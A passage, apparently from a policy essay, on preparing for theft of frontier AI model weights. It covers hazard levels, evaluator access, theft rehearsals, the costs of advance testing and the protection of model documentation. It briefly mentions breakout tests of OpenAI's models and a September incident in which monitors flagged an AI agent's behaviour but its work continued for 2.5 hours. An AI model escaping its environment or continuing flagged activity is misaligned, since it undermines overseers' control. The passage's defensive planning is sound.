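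Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies set common hazard levels for AI. A level assigned before a theft would give officials a rough first estimate of the damage, as a Top Secret marking does for a document. The government would need a provisional level for untested models, perhaps one step above that of the developer's most dangerous tested model.

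Evaluators' access matters as much as their expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. He says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment.

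If evaluators already had accounts and knew the staff, they could start work within hours of a theft. But they would also be more insiders whose accounts a thief could steal.

An access agreement written for releases may not cover a theft, so the developer and the government should agree in advance whether officials can test an unfinished checkpoint, where they would test it, and who may see the results. Testing on the developer's protected machines is usually safer than sending the weights to an agency, because it doesn't create another copy to guard. This doesn't hold if investigators suspect that the intruder can still reach those machines.

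### Rehearsing a theft

An exercise would show whether these preparations work together. Someone outside the security team could secretly choose a checkpoint, copy it to a safe location and leave realistic traces in the logs. The team would receive only an alert. Organisers would time how long the team took to identify the checkpoint, find its file, start the reference copy and give officials a first estimate.

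The organisers could make the exercise harder by locking the team out of its usual email or declaring one set of logs untrustworthy. They should also include some false alarms, since a team that knows every exercise involves a theft has no reason to report doubt.

OpenAI already has its strongest models try to break out of their research environment, which tests prevention. A theft exercise would test what happens when prevention fails. It might measure response times like those in the September incident. OpenAI's monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another 2.5 hours. A faster decision would have saved much more time than faster detection.

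A government exercise could be much simpler. Officials could spend an afternoon working through an invented theft, getting new test results every half hour and deciding each time whom to warn. They would probably find out quickly whether two agencies both expected to be in charge.

### The costs of preparing

Tests slow research if training has to stop for them. Thirteen weekly rounds of two days each would add 26 days to a 90-day run. Testing copies of the model while training continues avoids nearly all of that delay, though it still uses chips and staff time.

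A developer can roughly estimate how much it might spend on advance tests just to prepare for a theft. Suppose 100 units of harm in the worked example equal $1 billion. Having results on the first day saves $14 million compared with waiting two days for them, or $42 million compared with responding before any tests. If the chance of a theft is 2% a year, the expected saving is between $280,000 and $840,000 a year.

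If each round of tests costs $20,000, monthly tests cost $240,000 a year and weekly tests just over $1 million. With these invented figures, the risk of theft would justify monthly tests but not weekly ones. The developer can also use the results to decide how to contain the model and whether to release it, so the risk of theft doesn't have to justify the whole cost. But if the possible harm were so large that the developer would respond strongly even after a negative test, early results would be useful only for choosing whom to warn and what to defend.

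The preparations also create new things to steal. A thief who obtained a complete set of model files would learn which checkpoint was the most capable, where to find it and what it did best. The developer should store these files away from the weights, under different accounts, and let most staff see only the entries they need. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend that reports to regulators put details of defences against insiders in a separate confidential annex.

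Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive results on the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Officials could read them the same way before a theft. They would also need a sealed copy stored elsewhere, in case the intruder locks the developer out of its own files.
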